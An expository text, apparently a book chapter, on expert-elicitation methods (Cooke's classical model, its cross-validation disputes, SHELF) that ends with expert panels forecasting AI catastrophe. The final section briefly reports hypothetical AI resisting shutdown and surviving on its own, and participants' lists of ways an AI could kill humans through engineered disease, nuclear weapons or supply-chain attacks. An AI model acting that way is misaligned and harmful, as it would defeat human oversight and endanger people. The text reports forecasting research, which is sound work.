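The final distribution is a mixture of the experts' distributions f₁, f₂ and so on, using these weights:

f(x) = Σ wₑ fₑ(x) / Σ wₑ.

| Expert | Cal × Inf | Weight with no cut-off | Weight with a cut-off of 0.05 | Equal weight |
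|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.456 | 79.3% | 79.7% | 33.3% |
| B | 0.116 | 20.2% | 20.3% | 33.3% |
| C | 0.003 | 0.6% | 0 | 33.3% |

C's information score is three times A's, but C gets less than a hundredth of A's weight. Calibration scores within a panel often differ by factors of thousands, while information scores rarely differ more than a few-fold, so calibration mostly determines the weights.

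Now suppose the target question asks for the annual failure rate of some machine. A is 95% sure that it is below 1 in 1,000, B thinks it equally likely to be above or below, and C is 95% sure that it is above. With equal weights, the chance that the rate exceeds 1 in 1,000 is 50%. With the performance weights it is

0.797 × 0.05 + 0.203 × 0.5 = 14%.

C's warning has disappeared from the answer because C gave narrow ranges for ten percentages.

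The cut-off in this example is 0.05 for simplicity. In practice, analysts usually try each expert's calibration score as the cut-off. Each resulting mixture has quantiles for every seed, so they can score it as if it were another expert. They keep the cut-off whose mixture has the highest product of the two scores. Cooke (2016), in *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model*, gives a theoretical reason for having a cut-off. As the number of seeds grows, the shares in the bins approach the true probabilities. Anyone whose stated quantiles are wrong will eventually fall below any fixed cut-off, so experts who want influence do best in the long run by stating what they believe. The proof applies to an unlimited number of seeds, but a panel typically has about ten.

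Cooke and Goossens rejected the alternative of choosing the weights that give the mixture the best score, because on real data those weights often do not match how well the individual experts did. A poorly calibrated expert can get more weight than a well-calibrated one.

### Dikes and dams

A Dutch study used the model for dike rings, the closed loops of dikes that protect low-lying land. To estimate how often a ring might fail, the analysts needed the ratio of predicted to measured water levels in severe floods, more than 3.5 metres above the baseline. They had measurements for levels around 2 metres above it, so they used the ratio at those levels for seed questions. The 17 experts answered 87 questions, 47 of them seeds. Each measuring station supplied several of the 47 measurements, and experts had effectively given one answer per station, so Cooke and Goossens counted the 47 seeds as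 only ten when comparing this panel with others.

Another panel, of 11 experts, considered internal erosion in dams, in which water seeping through a dam carries its material away from the inside. They answered 74 questions, including 11 seeds. On the seeds, the two panels scored as follows:

| Panel and distribution | Calibration | Information | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dike rings, performance weights | 0.40 | 0.61 | 0.25 |
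| Dike rings, equal weights | 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.04 |
| Dike rings, best single expert | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.19 |
| Dams, performance weights | 0.62 | 1.25 | 0.77 |
| Dams, equal weights | 0.49 | 0.64 | 0.32 |
| Dams, best single expert | 0.01 | 2.36 | 0.03 |

For the dike rings, equal weights gave a narrow but badly calibrated distribution. Performance weights raised the calibration score eightfold, with a modest loss of information. The analysts could use the performance-weighted mixture for the severe floods, provided that experts who judged the ratio well at 2 metres also judged it well above 3.5 metres.

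On the dam panel, even the best expert had a calibration score of about 0.01, low enough for a statistician to reject that expert's probabilities. The mixtures scored far better. When overconfident experts disagree, a mixture of their distributions covers a wider range of values than any one of them, which corrects some of the overconfidence. Equal weights scored 0.49 and performance weights 0.62, but that difference means little with 11 seed questions, so the main gain from performance weights was a narrower distribution.

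### The Delft database

By 2006 analysts had used the model on 45 panels, on subjects including crane failures, volcanoes and bank losses. Cooke and Goossens collected the results, which comprised about 67,000 distributions from 521 experts. They compared three distributions for each panel by the product of calibration and information:

| Outcome | Panels |
|---|---|
| Performance weights beat both equal weights and the best expert | 27 |
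| Performance weights put everything on the best expert | 15 |
| The best expert beat both mixtures | 2 |
| Equal weights did best | 1 |

Most individual experts were poorly calibrated. Hanea and Nane found that 73% of 322 experts from these early studies had a calibration score below 0.05. Across 74 studies, fewer than 7% of mixtures scored below 0.05, whether the experts were weighted equally or not. Using a panel instead of a single expert therefore fixes much of the problem, even with equal weights.

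Seeds can also show that an entire panel has failed. Four experts on how radioactive material moves through soil answered 31 seeds, and each expert and every mixture of their answers had a calibration score of about 0.0001. Cooke and Goossens could find no better explanation than a small panel and bad luck. Without the seeds, the panel's average would have looked as credible as any other, though no choice of weights could have made it well calibrated.

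The comparisons in the table are in-sample, meaning analysts chose both the performance weights and the cut-off using the same seed questions on which they then scored the mixture. This favors performance weighting over equal weighting, which isn't fitted to the answers.

### Cross-validation

A fairer test withholds some seeds when calculating the weights. In *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, Colson and Cooke (2017) did this for 33 studies carried out between 2006 and March 2015. They used 80% of each panel's seeds to set the weights and the remaining 20% to score the resulting mixture. For a panel with ten seeds, they calculated weights from each of the 45 possible sets of eight, scored each mixture on the two withheld seeds, and averaged the scores.

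Performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies. If the two were equally good, the chance of at least 26 wins would be about 0.1%. The advantage was much smaller than in-sample, with the geometric mean ratio of their scores falling from 3.4 to 1.4.

Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019), in *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation*, extended the test to 49 studies, and performance weights outperformed equal weights in 42 of them. Performance weights had a lower average calibration score on the withheld seeds, 0.43 against 0.54, but did better overall because their distributions were considerably more concentrated. In the earlier 33 studies, their information scores had been about twice those of equal weights.

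The result therefore depends on how one values a narrower answer. Cooke and colleagues judged the mixtures by the product of calibration and information, which the performance weights are also designed to raise. A decision-maker who cared only about calibration would have done slightly better with equal weights. That preference is reasonable for a possible catastrophe, since too narrow a distribution can leave out the rates that matter most.

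Two withheld seeds are also a very coarse test of calibration. If one truth falls in each of the two middle bins, the score is 0.94. If either falls outside the 90% range instead, the score is at most 0.19. A single pair therefore gives almost no information about a mixture, and the test works only because it averages over many pairs and many studies.

Performance weights that beat equal weights in-sample did not always beat them on withheld seeds. For a panel on surgical procedures, performance weights had an in-sample product of 0.61 against 0.36 for equal weights, but they scored less than half as well as equal weights on the withheld seeds. For a panel on errors by flight crews, they scored more than seven times as well as equal weights on the withheld seeds. Colson and Cooke suggest that analysts test performance weights on withheld seeds in each study and consider equal weights if performance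 weights fail. Cooke and Goossens had also said that there is no scientific objection to equal weights when the resulting mixture is acceptably calibrated.

In 18 of the same 33 studies, averaging the experts' quantiles instead of mixing their distributions produced a calibration score below 0.05. The geometric mean that the NRC staff used for pipe breaks averages quantiles on a logarithmic scale. The 33 studies did not test that version, but it leaves out the experts' disagreement in the same way.

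### The dispute over withholding one seed at a time

Earlier tests had given performance weights less support. Robert Clemen, who first asked how the model would perform on withheld seeds, removed one seed at a time, recalculated the weights and scored the mixture on the removed seed. Performance weights outperformed equal weights in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be due to chance. Shi-Woei Lin and Chih-Hsing Cheng used the same method and found a significant advantage across 28 studies, but none when they expanded the set to 40.

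Cooke's reply is that removing one seed at a time is biased against performance weights, and he illustrates this with a coin. One expert says that the chance of heads is 0.8 and another says 0.2. After five heads and five tails, the evidence supports them equally, so they get equal weights and the mixture gives heads a chance of 0.5. Now remove one tail. The remaining tosses favour the first expert by four to one, so the mixture gives heads a chance of

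0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68,

and the missing tail a chance of only 0.32. Removing a head has the opposite effect. Over the ten tosses, the probability that the mixtures assign to what happened is (0.32/0.5)¹⁰, or about 1%, of what it would have been with equal weights.

He is right that removing a question helps the experts who got it wrong, just before the analyst scores the mixture on that question. But removing one toss in the example raised the first expert's weight from 50% to 80%, which also shows how easily the weights can change. Withholding 20% of the seeds, as Colson and Cooke did, does not eliminate the effect, because those seeds are also missing when the analyst sets the weights.

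Cooke also disputes the critics' calculations. The in-sample scores the critics published often differ from those in the Delft database, sometimes enormously. For the space debris panel, Lin and Cheng gave the performance weights a product of 0.000006, compared with 0.25 in the database. Cooke could not tell which panel they meant in six of their first 28 studies. Some of the database's scores came from old software that handled very low values badly, so some discrepancies may not be the critics' mistakes. The program that Colson and Cooke used also contained errors when it was first published. Its users have since corrected them, and its results now match those of the standard software exactly. Cooke, who invented the method, co-wrote the studies with the most favourable results, but the data are public, so others can repeat the tests.

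### Whether some experts really are better

Equal weights would make sense if the differences between experts' scores were only luck. To test this, Cooke and colleagues randomly assigned the panel's answers to each seed question to imaginary experts, then scored these experts in the usual way. They repeated this 1,000 times per study. If luck explained the differences, the real panels' scores should have resembled those of the shuffled panels.

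In 42 of the 49 studies, the real panel's average calibration score was above the median for its shuffled versions. The chance of this happening by luck is less than one in five million, so some experts did consistently better than their colleagues across a panel's seed questions. The researchers also estimated that assuming this of every panel would be a mistake in about 22% of cases, where the differences could still be luck.

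This is stronger evidence than the cross-validation because it does not require analysts to split a small set of seed questions. But it supports only the narrower conclusion that experts differ. It does not show whether Cooke's formula turns those differences into good weights.

Performance weights also improved single best guesses, which the scores do not directly reward. Across the 49 studies, a plain average of the experts' medians was typically about 1.6 times as far from the truth as the median of the performance-weighted mixture. Much of this gain came from mixing the distributions, since the median of the equal-weight mixture was also closer to the truth than the plain average. Switching from equal to performance weights reduced the typical error by roughly another fifth. The weights were tested on the same questions used to set them, so their advantage on new questions is probably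 smaller.

### Few seeds, unstable weights and a single winner

Ten seed questions are too few to measure calibration well. Hanea and Nane show that the chi-square distribution is a bad approximation with so few, and they construct an example in which the resulting scores are misleading. Two experts give the same 5% and 95% quantiles on ten seeds, but four of one expert's medians are exactly right. The scoring rule counts a truth equal to the median in the bin below it, so this expert has 1, 6, 2 and 1 truths in the four bins and scores 0.39, while the expert with the less accurate medians scores 0.83.

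They advise analysts not to take such differences seriously, and to treat scores above about 0.05 as simply good. But Cooke's weights are proportional to the scores, so in this example the expert with the better medians would get about half the other's weight. An analyst who accepts the advice has good reason to give well-calibrated experts similar weights, or at least to check how much doing so would change the answer.

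The weights can also change drastically with the choice of seeds. A 2018 panel on melting ice sheets had 20 experts and 16 seeds. Cooke and colleagues calculated the weights for each of the 560 ways of choosing 13 seeds. Twelve experts never received any weight. Of the other eight, seven had a weight of 0 for some choices of seeds and 1 for others. The researchers accept that this kind of test supports the method in general and cannot validate one panel's weights. That general support is of limited use to someone who needs a single distribution from a single panel, because leaving out a different three seeds could have given them another expert's opinion.

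In 15 of the 45 panels in the Delft database, one expert received all the weight. Clients often ask why the other experts received none. Cooke and Goossens answer that zero weight does not mean zero value, because the experts who received weight had already contributed the same knowledge. That may be true of knowledge about the seeds, but the scores cannot show that it is true of the target. An engineer who knows about a particular crack in a dam could receive no weight after giving poor ranges on every seed. The analysts record each expert's reasoning, so the crack would appear in their notes, but it would not affect the distribution.

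Experts with zero weight still help set the intervals for the information scores. Hanea and Nane cite an earlier panel on ice sheets, where removing one such expert entirely lowered the mixture's calibration score from 0.7 to 0.3. They present this as evidence that the expert mattered, but they had dismissed a difference of about the same size as unimportant in their example with ten seeds.

The cross-validation results offer some support for relying mostly on one expert when a panel has an outstanding one. In the 49 studies, performance weights typically scored 2.0 times as high as equal weights when one expert received all the weight, and 1.4 times as high otherwise. Combining the best experts can even make the result worse. In a defence study with 13 seeds, three experts tied for the highest possible calibration score, 0.93, but their mixture scored lower than any of them alone. Removing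 one of the three restored the score. Hanea and Nane suspect that correlations between the experts' answers caused this, but do not know exactly how.

### From ordinary seeds to a rate of one in a million

Cross-validation and shuffling both compare seed questions with other seed questions, but the weights apply to target questions, whose answers usually remain unknown. Cooke and Goossens acknowledge that if differences in skill did not persist beyond the seed questions, this would "cast a long shadow" over performance weights.

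In one study, the answers to the target questions became known a year later. Five employees of a property investment firm estimated 16 published office rents in Dutch cities, which were the seeds, and the rents of 15 properties the firm managed, which were the targets. One portfolio manager received all the weight. On the seeds, the performance-weighted distribution had a calibration score of 0.33, compared with 0.06 for the equal-weight mixture. Over all 31 questions, the scores were 0.82 and 0.005. This supports the idea that skill carries over from seeds to targets, though both were office rents of similar size. The equal-weight medians were slightly closer to the truth on the seeds, but the calibration score does not reward this.

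Other evidence suggests that skill at one kind of judgment may not carry over to another. Hanea and Nane cite two studies in which experts who were better at giving ranges for single quantities tended to be worse at judging the dependence between quantities. This is a serious concern for common-cause failures, such as that of the three control rods in WASH-1400, because an expert could accurately estimate the chance that one rod fails and still misjudge the chance that all three fail together.

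Lengths and pressures are also easier to estimate than rates, as Mosleh and Feldman's comparison showed. A panel that is well calibrated on seed questions about water levels may therefore still give ranges that are much too narrow for a failure rate.

One remedy is to use rates of around one in a million as seeds, but these rates must already be known. Learning such a rate to within about a factor of two takes several events, and so several million units of exposure. Activities with enormous exposure, such as airline flights or vaccinations, can provide such rates, but they may be outside the experts' field. A specialist in reactor pipes may know nothing about vaccine reactions. Within the experts' own field, the known rates are usually those of common events. The NRC could have used small pipe breaks as seeds, but these would not have tested the panel's far lower estimates for the largest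 break.

The calibration score also ignores how far an expert misses. If an expert's 95% quantile for a failure rate is 1 in 100,000, the score treats true rates of 1 in 90,000 and 1 in 10 the same, because both fall in the top bin. This may not matter much for an ordinary quantity, but the highest rates can dominate the mean for a catastrophe.

The construction of the mixture makes this worse. Suppose the experts' outer quantiles for a rate extend from one in a billion to 1 in 100,000 a year, which is four orders of magnitude. Extending that interval by 10% at each end, on a logarithmic scale, moves the upper limit to

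10⁻⁵ × 10^0.4 = 2.5 × 10⁻⁵, or 1 in 40,000.

Every mixture then gives zero probability to any higher rate. The most worried expert's 95% quantile and the analyst's choice of a 10% extension determine this limit, and the seed questions don't test it. An analyst can choose a larger extension, and for a rare catastrophe should at least report how much that changes the mean.

The dike-ring panel's seed questions concerned water about 2 metres above the baseline, and its target questions concerned water more than 3.5 metres above it. With enough measurements, an analyst could partly test whether skill carries over by scoring the experts separately at half a metre, 1 metre and 2 metres. If their calibration got worse as the water rose, the analyst would have reason to widen their ranges for severe floods, and if their ranking changed, the weights would be hard to defend. Stable results would support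 using the weights at 3.5 metres but could not rule out effects that occur only in severe floods.

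## SHELF: agreeing one distribution through facilitated discussion

In the Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF), experts answer privately, explain their reasons to one another, and then agree on one distribution with a facilitator's help. Unlike the classical model, SHELF does not score experts on seed questions. The statisticians Tony O'Hagan and Jeremy Oakley developed it, and the University of Sheffield describes it as a package of documents, templates and software. The European Food Safety Authority recommends SHELF as one of three protocols, along with the classical model and a form of the Delphi method, in which experts answer in rounds and see summaries of each other's replies.

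### Before anyone gives a number

Suppose a manufacturer has designed a new hydrogen tank for lorries. No tank of this kind has ever burst, and a regulator wants to know the burst rate per tank-year.

The organisers first choose the experts. *Expert Knowledge Elicitation* (O'Hagan, 2019) recommends four to eight who will listen to one another, and advises against inviting anyone who would naturally defer to another member. An eminent specialist with immovable opinions can send them in writing instead of joining the panel. NASA's engineers at the Marshall centre reported to the managers who disagreed with them about the Shuttle's engines, so under this advice the two groups would not have sat on the same panel.

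The organisers also compile an evidence dossier, which in this case might include pressure tests, inspection reports and the failure records of older tanks. The experts read a draft and add what is missing. People tend to judge an event as more likely if they can easily recall examples of it, and they remember recent evidence and their own work best. The dossier gives the experts the rest of the evidence to consider too.

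At the workshop, the experts declare their interests and practise by estimating a different quantity. In his chapter on SHELF in *Elicitation* (Dias, Morton and Quigley, 2018), John Paul Gosling suggests revealing the true value after the practice round so that experts can see whether their ranges were too narrow. The group then agrees on an exact definition of the quantity they will estimate for the study, such as bursts per tank-year in normal road use, excluding crashes.

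### Private judgments

Each expert first writes down a plausible range, wide enough that they would be very surprised if the true value fell outside it. The facilitator then asks them to imagine hearing that the value lies just beyond one end. If they would believe this, the range is too narrow. Thinking about the extremes first helps counter overconfidence.

Next, each expert gives a median and then divides the range further, by one of two main methods:

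- **Quartiles.** The expert finds the value that splits the part below the median into two equally likely halves, then does the same above the median. The results are the 25% and 75% quantiles.
- **Tertiles.** The expert gives two values that divide the whole range into three equally likely parts.

In a third method, called roulette, experts place counters in about ten bins to show how likely the true value is to fall in each. The method is easy to use, but people tend to spread the counters too evenly.

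The facilitator suggests no numbers at this stage because the experts would anchor on them. O'Hagan asked roughly 180 people on his courses for the probability that England and Wales had more than 2 million Muslims, and for the probability that they had more than 8 million. Those who saw the 8 million question first gave higher probabilities, on average, to both. The pipe-break panel, by contrast, began with rates the NRC had supplied.

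SHELF also avoids the 5% and 95% quantiles that the classical model normally uses. O'Hagan asked another class for an upper limit on a taxi journey's time. He asked some for a time they were 95% confident it would not exceed, and others for a time they were "almost sure" it would not exceed. Both groups' first answers averaged about 90 minutes, so they apparently did not distinguish "95% confident" from "almost sure". This was a single small sample, but it agrees with research showing that people estimate proportions and medians fairly well but struggle with the tails of distributions. *The probabilistic elicitation of subjective data* (2014), a guide by Dstl, the UK's defence science laboratory, summarises that research.

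### Counting bursts instead of judging decimals

An engineer may have no feel for the difference between 0.00001 and 0.00003 bursts per tank-year. Asking for the average number of bursts in a million tank-years is easier to answer. Dstl suggests a similar question for qualitative judgments, such as how many times out of ten a commander would take a certain action.

The words "on average" matter because an expert who includes random variation in the number of bursts will give too wide a distribution for the rate. If the true rate is 10 per million tank-years, the number in any one million will fall between 5 and 15 only about nine times in ten. The imagined fleet also has to be large. In 10,000 tank-years, the most likely number of bursts is zero whether the rate is 10 or 30 per million, so the answers would hardly distinguish between the two rates.

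Suppose the four engineers choose the tertile method and give these rates per million tank-years:

| Engineer | Plausible range | Lower tertile | Median | Upper tertile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5–200 | 6 | 10 | 18 |
| B | 2–500 | 22 | 40 | 75 |
| C | 20–1,000 | 75 | 120 | 200 |
| D | 1–300 | 11 | 20 | 35 |

SHELF's answer sheets can show the range as a line for the expert to divide. On an ordinary scale from 0.5 to 1,000, the midpoint is about 500, and all four medians lie in the first eighth of the line. An expert dividing it by eye would probably put the median much too high. On a logarithmic scale, equal distances represent equal ratios, so rates of 5 and 50 are as far apart as 50 and 500, and the midpoint is √(0.5 × 1,000), or about 22. A median means the same thing on either scale.

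The wording of the questions needs similar care. Dstl suggests asking for the "most likely" value to avoid confusing the expert, and treats the answer as the median. The most likely value equals the median in a symmetric distribution, but not in a skewed one. For example, a log-normal distribution with a median of 30 and quartiles of 10 and 90 has a most likely value of about 2.

### Discussion and the rational impartial observer

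The facilitator now shows everyone's answers and fitted curves and asks for the reasons behind the differences. Engineer C might explain that the high rate they gave reflects cracked liners in three prototypes. A replies that the manufacturer has since changed the liner, and B points out that nobody has tested the new one through a winter. The facilitator brings in quieter members, writes down the main points and stops repetition, so that an argument doesn't get extra weight because two people make it.

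The engineers will still disagree after this exchange, so in SHELF they describe what a rational impartial observer, called RIO, might reasonably believe after seeing their private answers and hearing the discussion. RIO would not fully agree with any of them, but would find some arguments stronger than others. C can therefore accept a group distribution centred below C's own estimate without giving up that estimate.

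O'Hagan recommends a different method for this second round, so that the experts don't just bargain over their earlier medians. The usual choice is the probabilities method, in which the facilitator picks three values and asks what probability RIO would give to the true rate being above or below each one. Each outer value should have a probability of 20% to 30% beyond it. The middle one should have about 40% or 60% below it, because 50% is too easy an answer. New numbers are less likely to act as anchors by now, since the group has already discussed many. The group can instead give quartiles, as the four engineers do here. They agree that RIO's quartiles would be 10, 30 and 90 bursts per million tank-years.

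An equal-weight mixture of their private distributions would have quartiles of about 10, 32 and 97, so the discussion hardly changed the result in this example. If they had agreed on quartiles of 25, 30 and 36, the group would have claimed more certainty than any member had privately. The facilitator should then ask what they had learned in the discussion to justify the extra certainty.

RIO resembles the "informed technical community" that SSHAC wanted earthquake panels to represent, but RIO has heard only the people in the room and read only their dossier. If all four engineers come from the same school of thought, RIO's view will not reflect other schools.

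O'Hagan describes a case from July 2014, when five experts estimated how the rate of long-term illness among people aged 85 and over in the UK would change by 2035. The group gave a 20% probability to a rise of more than 4%, although four of the five had privately given it 25% or more. O'Hagan, who facilitated, writes that he questioned the figure and that the experts had reasons for keeping it, but that the written record omits the exchange. He concedes that a reader would rightly wonder whether the group's judgments were defensible.

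### Three curves through the same quartiles

Three quartiles do not determine a whole distribution, so the facilitator has to fit a curve. For each family of curves, the software finds the parameters that minimise

Σ [F(xᵢ) − pᵢ]²,

where F(xᵢ) is the probability the curve gives to values below xᵢ, and pᵢ is the probability the experts gave. The software's guide, *SHELF overview*, has an example in which two experts agree on quartiles of 25%, 30% and 40% for a candidate's share of the vote. Depending on the family, the fitted 95% quantile is anywhere from 48.6% to 64.1%.

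For a rare failure the differences can be much larger. These three curves all fit the engineers' quartiles of 10, 30 and 90:

| Curve | 95% quantile | 99% quantile | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamma | 1 in 4,400 | 1 in 2,600 | 1 in 16,000 |
| Log-normal | 1 in 2,300 | 1 in 750 | 1 in 8,800 |
| Log Student-t | 1 in 1,100 | 1 in 49 | infinite |

The log-normal and the log Student-t (with three degrees of freedom, the software's default) match the quartiles exactly, and the gamma matches the quartiles' probabilities to within three percentage points. The analyst therefore cannot use least squares to choose between the first two, though their 99% quantiles differ by a factor of 15. The log Student-t has an infinite mean because its upper tail falls so slowly. If the analyst truncates the tail, the mean depends on the cutoff.

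In SHELF's feedback step, the facilitator tells the experts what a curve implies and asks whether they believe it. They would reject the log Student-t, which gives a 1 in 1,000 chance that each tank bursts more than 70 times a year. It also gives nearly 5% probability to rates above 1,000 per million, which even the most worried engineer would find very surprising. Gosling's version of the fitting formula penalizes a curve for putting probability outside the plausible range, whereas O'Hagan generally leaves the range out of the fit.

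Feedback helps less in choosing between the gamma and the log-normal. The log-normal gives a 1.6% chance to rates above 1,000 per million and the gamma almost none, and an expert who calls such rates "very surprising" could mean either. Gosling accepts that experts cannot tell well-fitting distributions apart. SHELF avoids asking about the tails because people judge them badly, so the facilitator's choice of curve determines them. This may matter little for the number of ill people in 2035, but for a burst tank it changes the 99% quantile by a factor of 3.5 and the mean by a factor of 1.8, so the analyst should report the result for more than one curve.

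The choice of distribution also affects later updating. The fitted gamma is equivalent to observing about 0.59 bursts in 9,300 tank-years, so new bursts and tank-years can be added to those figures. The log-normal has to be updated numerically, and its heavier tail allows a bad record to raise the estimate further.

### SHELF and the classical method on the same panel

Williams, Wilson and Wilson (2020), in *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF*, used both methods with the same experts. The experts were three consultants in neurology and neurophysiology who were helping to plan a trial of a new test for motor neurone disease. They had eight to 25 years of research experience, and two of them had helped write the trial's grant application.

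The consultants answered ten seed questions alone, using an online tool, and later answered the same questions as a group under SHELF. For each seed question, Williams and colleagues calculated the classical model's weights from the other nine. They then compared the results on three scores:

| Distribution | Squared error of median (lower is better) | Logarithmic score (lower is better) | Quadratic score (higher is better) |
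|---|---|---|---|
| SHELF | 18.8 | 34.9 | 0.64 |
| Classical method | 14.7 | 36.3 | 0.50 |
| Equal weights | 26.6 | 37.3 | 0.51 |
| Expert 3 | 24.7 | 40.2 | 0.29 |
| Expert 2 | 26.9 | 45.9 | 0.19 |
| Expert 1 | 2,939.8 | 48.5 | 0.18 |

The logarithmic score is minus the logarithm of the probability density at the true answer. The quadratic score also rewards density at the true answer, but includes a penalty for concentrated distributions. SHELF did best on both, while the classical method had the most accurate medians. All three ways of combining the experts beat every individual on the last two scores, but on the first, equal weights did slightly worse than Expert 3.

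SHELF's lead over the classical method was small. If the logarithmic scores are totals over the ten questions, SHELF put about 15% more probability density on the true answer to a typical question. Three experts and ten questions are too few to show that the lead was more than luck.

The comparison also favoured SHELF in two ways. The group session was the consultants' second attempt at the questions, and this time a facilitator was there to clear up misunderstandings. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that this help may have improved SHELF's results. They also tested the classical method by leaving out one seed at a time, a procedure Cooke considers biased against performance weights.

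SHELF's distributions tended to be narrower than the others, both on the seed questions and on the quantities the trial needed. The consultants disagreed most about how often the new test would be positive in patients whom the standard test never diagnosed. The mathematical methods gave vague distributions for this quantity, while SHELF gave a narrower one with a single peak. Williams and colleagues note that the narrowing could reflect shared knowledge or overconfidence. None of this tested either method on a very rare event.

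### Discussion or scoring

O'Hagan prefers discussion mainly because it lets experts use each other's knowledge. In the tank example, B knew that nobody had tested the new liner through a winter, but A did not. Under the classical model, B's knowledge would have affected only B's distribution. In SHELF, all four engineers can take it into account, and they can give weight to a good argument whoever makes it.

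His second reason is that a Bayesian probability is somebody's degree of belief, but no expert holds the belief that a weighted average represents. SHELF's result is at least notionally RIO's belief. O'Hagan adds that no fixed pooling rule can satisfy two reasonable consistency conditions at once. A defender of pooling can reply that a regulator needs a distribution that predicts well, whether or not anyone believes it. RIO is also imaginary, so we have only the experts' word that such a person would hold these beliefs.

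The evidence on prediction does not clearly favour discussion, and Clemen and Winkler's review favoured simple averages. O'Hagan writes that nobody can say which of the leading protocols, SHELF included, is best, because a proper trial would have to assign many real experts at random to different protocols, on many questions whose answers later became known. *Recommendations on the Use of Structured Expert Elicitation Protocols* (Soares, Colson and colleagues, 2024) compared five protocols for use in health care and also made no specific recommendation on practice. One of the five, IDEA, is a compromise in which experts discuss their first answers but then revise them separately for pooling.

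Critics of group methods worry that a senior or forceful member will dominate. SHELF guards against this through the choice of members, the facilitator's control of the discussion, and the private answers that experts write down beforehand. The private answers are the strongest safeguard, because a reader can see how far the group moved and towards which expert's answer. But the record keeps individual comments anonymous, so a reader may see that the group moved towards one expert without learning that this was the most senior person present.

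Seeking agreement also tends to make groups overconfident. RIO reduces the pressure to agree, since nobody has to give up a personal opinion. O'Hagan reports that, in his experience, experts taking RIO's perspective have never failed to agree on a distribution. This could be because the idea works, or because experts will accept almost any reasonable curve at the end of a long day. Gosling warns that they may do so after a few rounds of feedback.

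All of these safeguards depend on the facilitator. Gosling accepts that a poor facilitator could influence the result more than they could under a mathematical rule. According to the University of Sheffield's SHELF website, an untrained facilitator who follows the documents carefully should be able to run a competent elicitation, but O'Hagan writes that the protocol needs an experienced one. Others can check the work afterwards if the facilitator fills in the forms, but even one of SHELF's developers left something important out of the 2014 record.

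The most serious objection for rare failures is that SHELF has no built-in test of the experts' calibration. The University of Sheffield's *Approaching uncertainty* quotes Oakley: "If the experts really don't know then that's what SHELF will show." That is true only if the experts realise that they don't know. Four engineers can honestly agree on a range that is far too narrow, and nothing in the protocol would reveal it. O'Hagan replies that the classical model's tests mostly show how well seed questions predict other seed questions. But an imperfect test is better than none, and the Williams study shows that a SHELF group can answer seed questions too. A facilitator could use them to check the group's calibration without weighting the experts, though this would take more time.

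### Where analysts have used it

Nobody seems to have published a use of SHELF on an unprecedented technical failure. Neither Gosling's survey of applications nor the University of Sheffield's list of examples includes one. Sheffield's examples come mostly from health care and drug development.

The example in Gosling's survey closest to a technology catastrophe is the failure of water pipes. Experts placed paper clips on a timeline to show when pipes would fail, and then gave quartiles. But pipes fail regularly, and the researchers combined the answers with formulas instead of asking the group to agree on one distribution. Another team used SHELF to estimate the rate and cost of exotic disease outbreaks in British livestock. The experts considered 40 quantities over four days and began to repeat earlier answers, which would be a problem for an analyst who wanted to split a catastrophe into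 dozens of steps.

Health economists have used SHELF to extrapolate beyond their data. Soares and colleagues describe a study in which clinicians estimated the survival of patients with a blood cancer after a new treatment, for years that the original study had not yet covered. This extrapolation resembles the one from moderate to severe floods in the Dutch dike study. The clinicians could at least start from the survival curve so far, whereas engineers estimating the burst rate of a new tank have no bursts to start from.

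## AI catastrophe: what the expert panels of 2022 to 2026 were asked and answered

Between 2022 and 2026, four panels estimated the probability of a catastrophe caused by AI. The Forecasting Research Institute, a group that studies how to make and test forecasts, ran three of them. The fourth consisted of 272 specialists in AI risk who took part in a Delphi study.

### The 2022 tournament

In the Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 people spent June to October 2022 forecasting threats to humanity, including nuclear war, pandemics and AI. About half were specialists. The others were superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in earlier forecasting competitions, mostly on political and economic questions with short horizons. The participants gave forecasts, defended them in writing and revised them in teams. Hadshar, in a summary written with the Institute, gives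 their median answers on AI:

| Event caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 10% of humans die within five years | 88 superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| | 30 AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Fewer than 5,000 humans remain | 88 superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| | 29 AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The experts' median probability of extinction from AI was eight times the superforecasters' for 2100 and 200 times theirs for 2030. The superforecasters also thought nuclear weapons were almost twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity by 2100. Yet when the Institute asked how they would divide an extra $10,000 among the risks, both groups gave AI the largest share.

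The teams argued mainly about whether powerful enough AI would arrive within the forecast period and how it could kill everyone. Doubters argued that it would be hard to reach millions of people in remote places, and expected humans to defend themselves. Worried participants listed engineered diseases, nuclear weapons and attacks on supply chains as possible methods, and replied that an AI system might need to succeed only once.

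Different expectations about the speed of AI progress explain only a small part of the gap. After the tournament, the Institute asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence would exist by 2070. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' from 2% to 6%. The experts' median was about nine times the superforecasters' before the assumption and six times after it.

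Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views through discussion over four months, despite incentives to share their best arguments. They suspect that participants looked for evidence confirming what they already thought, since nobody would soon prove them wrong. They point to the forecasts of the people most worried about AI, which were extreme for the distant future but not for the next few years.

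### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried specialists

In April and May 2023 the Institute held a longer, more focused discussion called an adversarial collaboration. It recruited 11 people who thought an AI catastrophe very unlikely, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 specialists who were seriously concerned. Over eight weeks the typical sceptic spent 80 hours and the typical concerned participant 31. They forecast the chance that by 2100 AI would cause either human extinction or a collapse from which humanity would not recover for at least a million years.

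The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, though many participants said that something other than the discussion had changed their minds. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to notice AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

The participants also looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would bring the two sides closer. One of the best was whether an outside evaluator would find that AI systems could survive on their own, including by resisting attempts to shut them down. On average, the participants' forecasts implied that learning the answer would narrow a typical gap of 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. The two sides therefore expected to still disagree in 2030.

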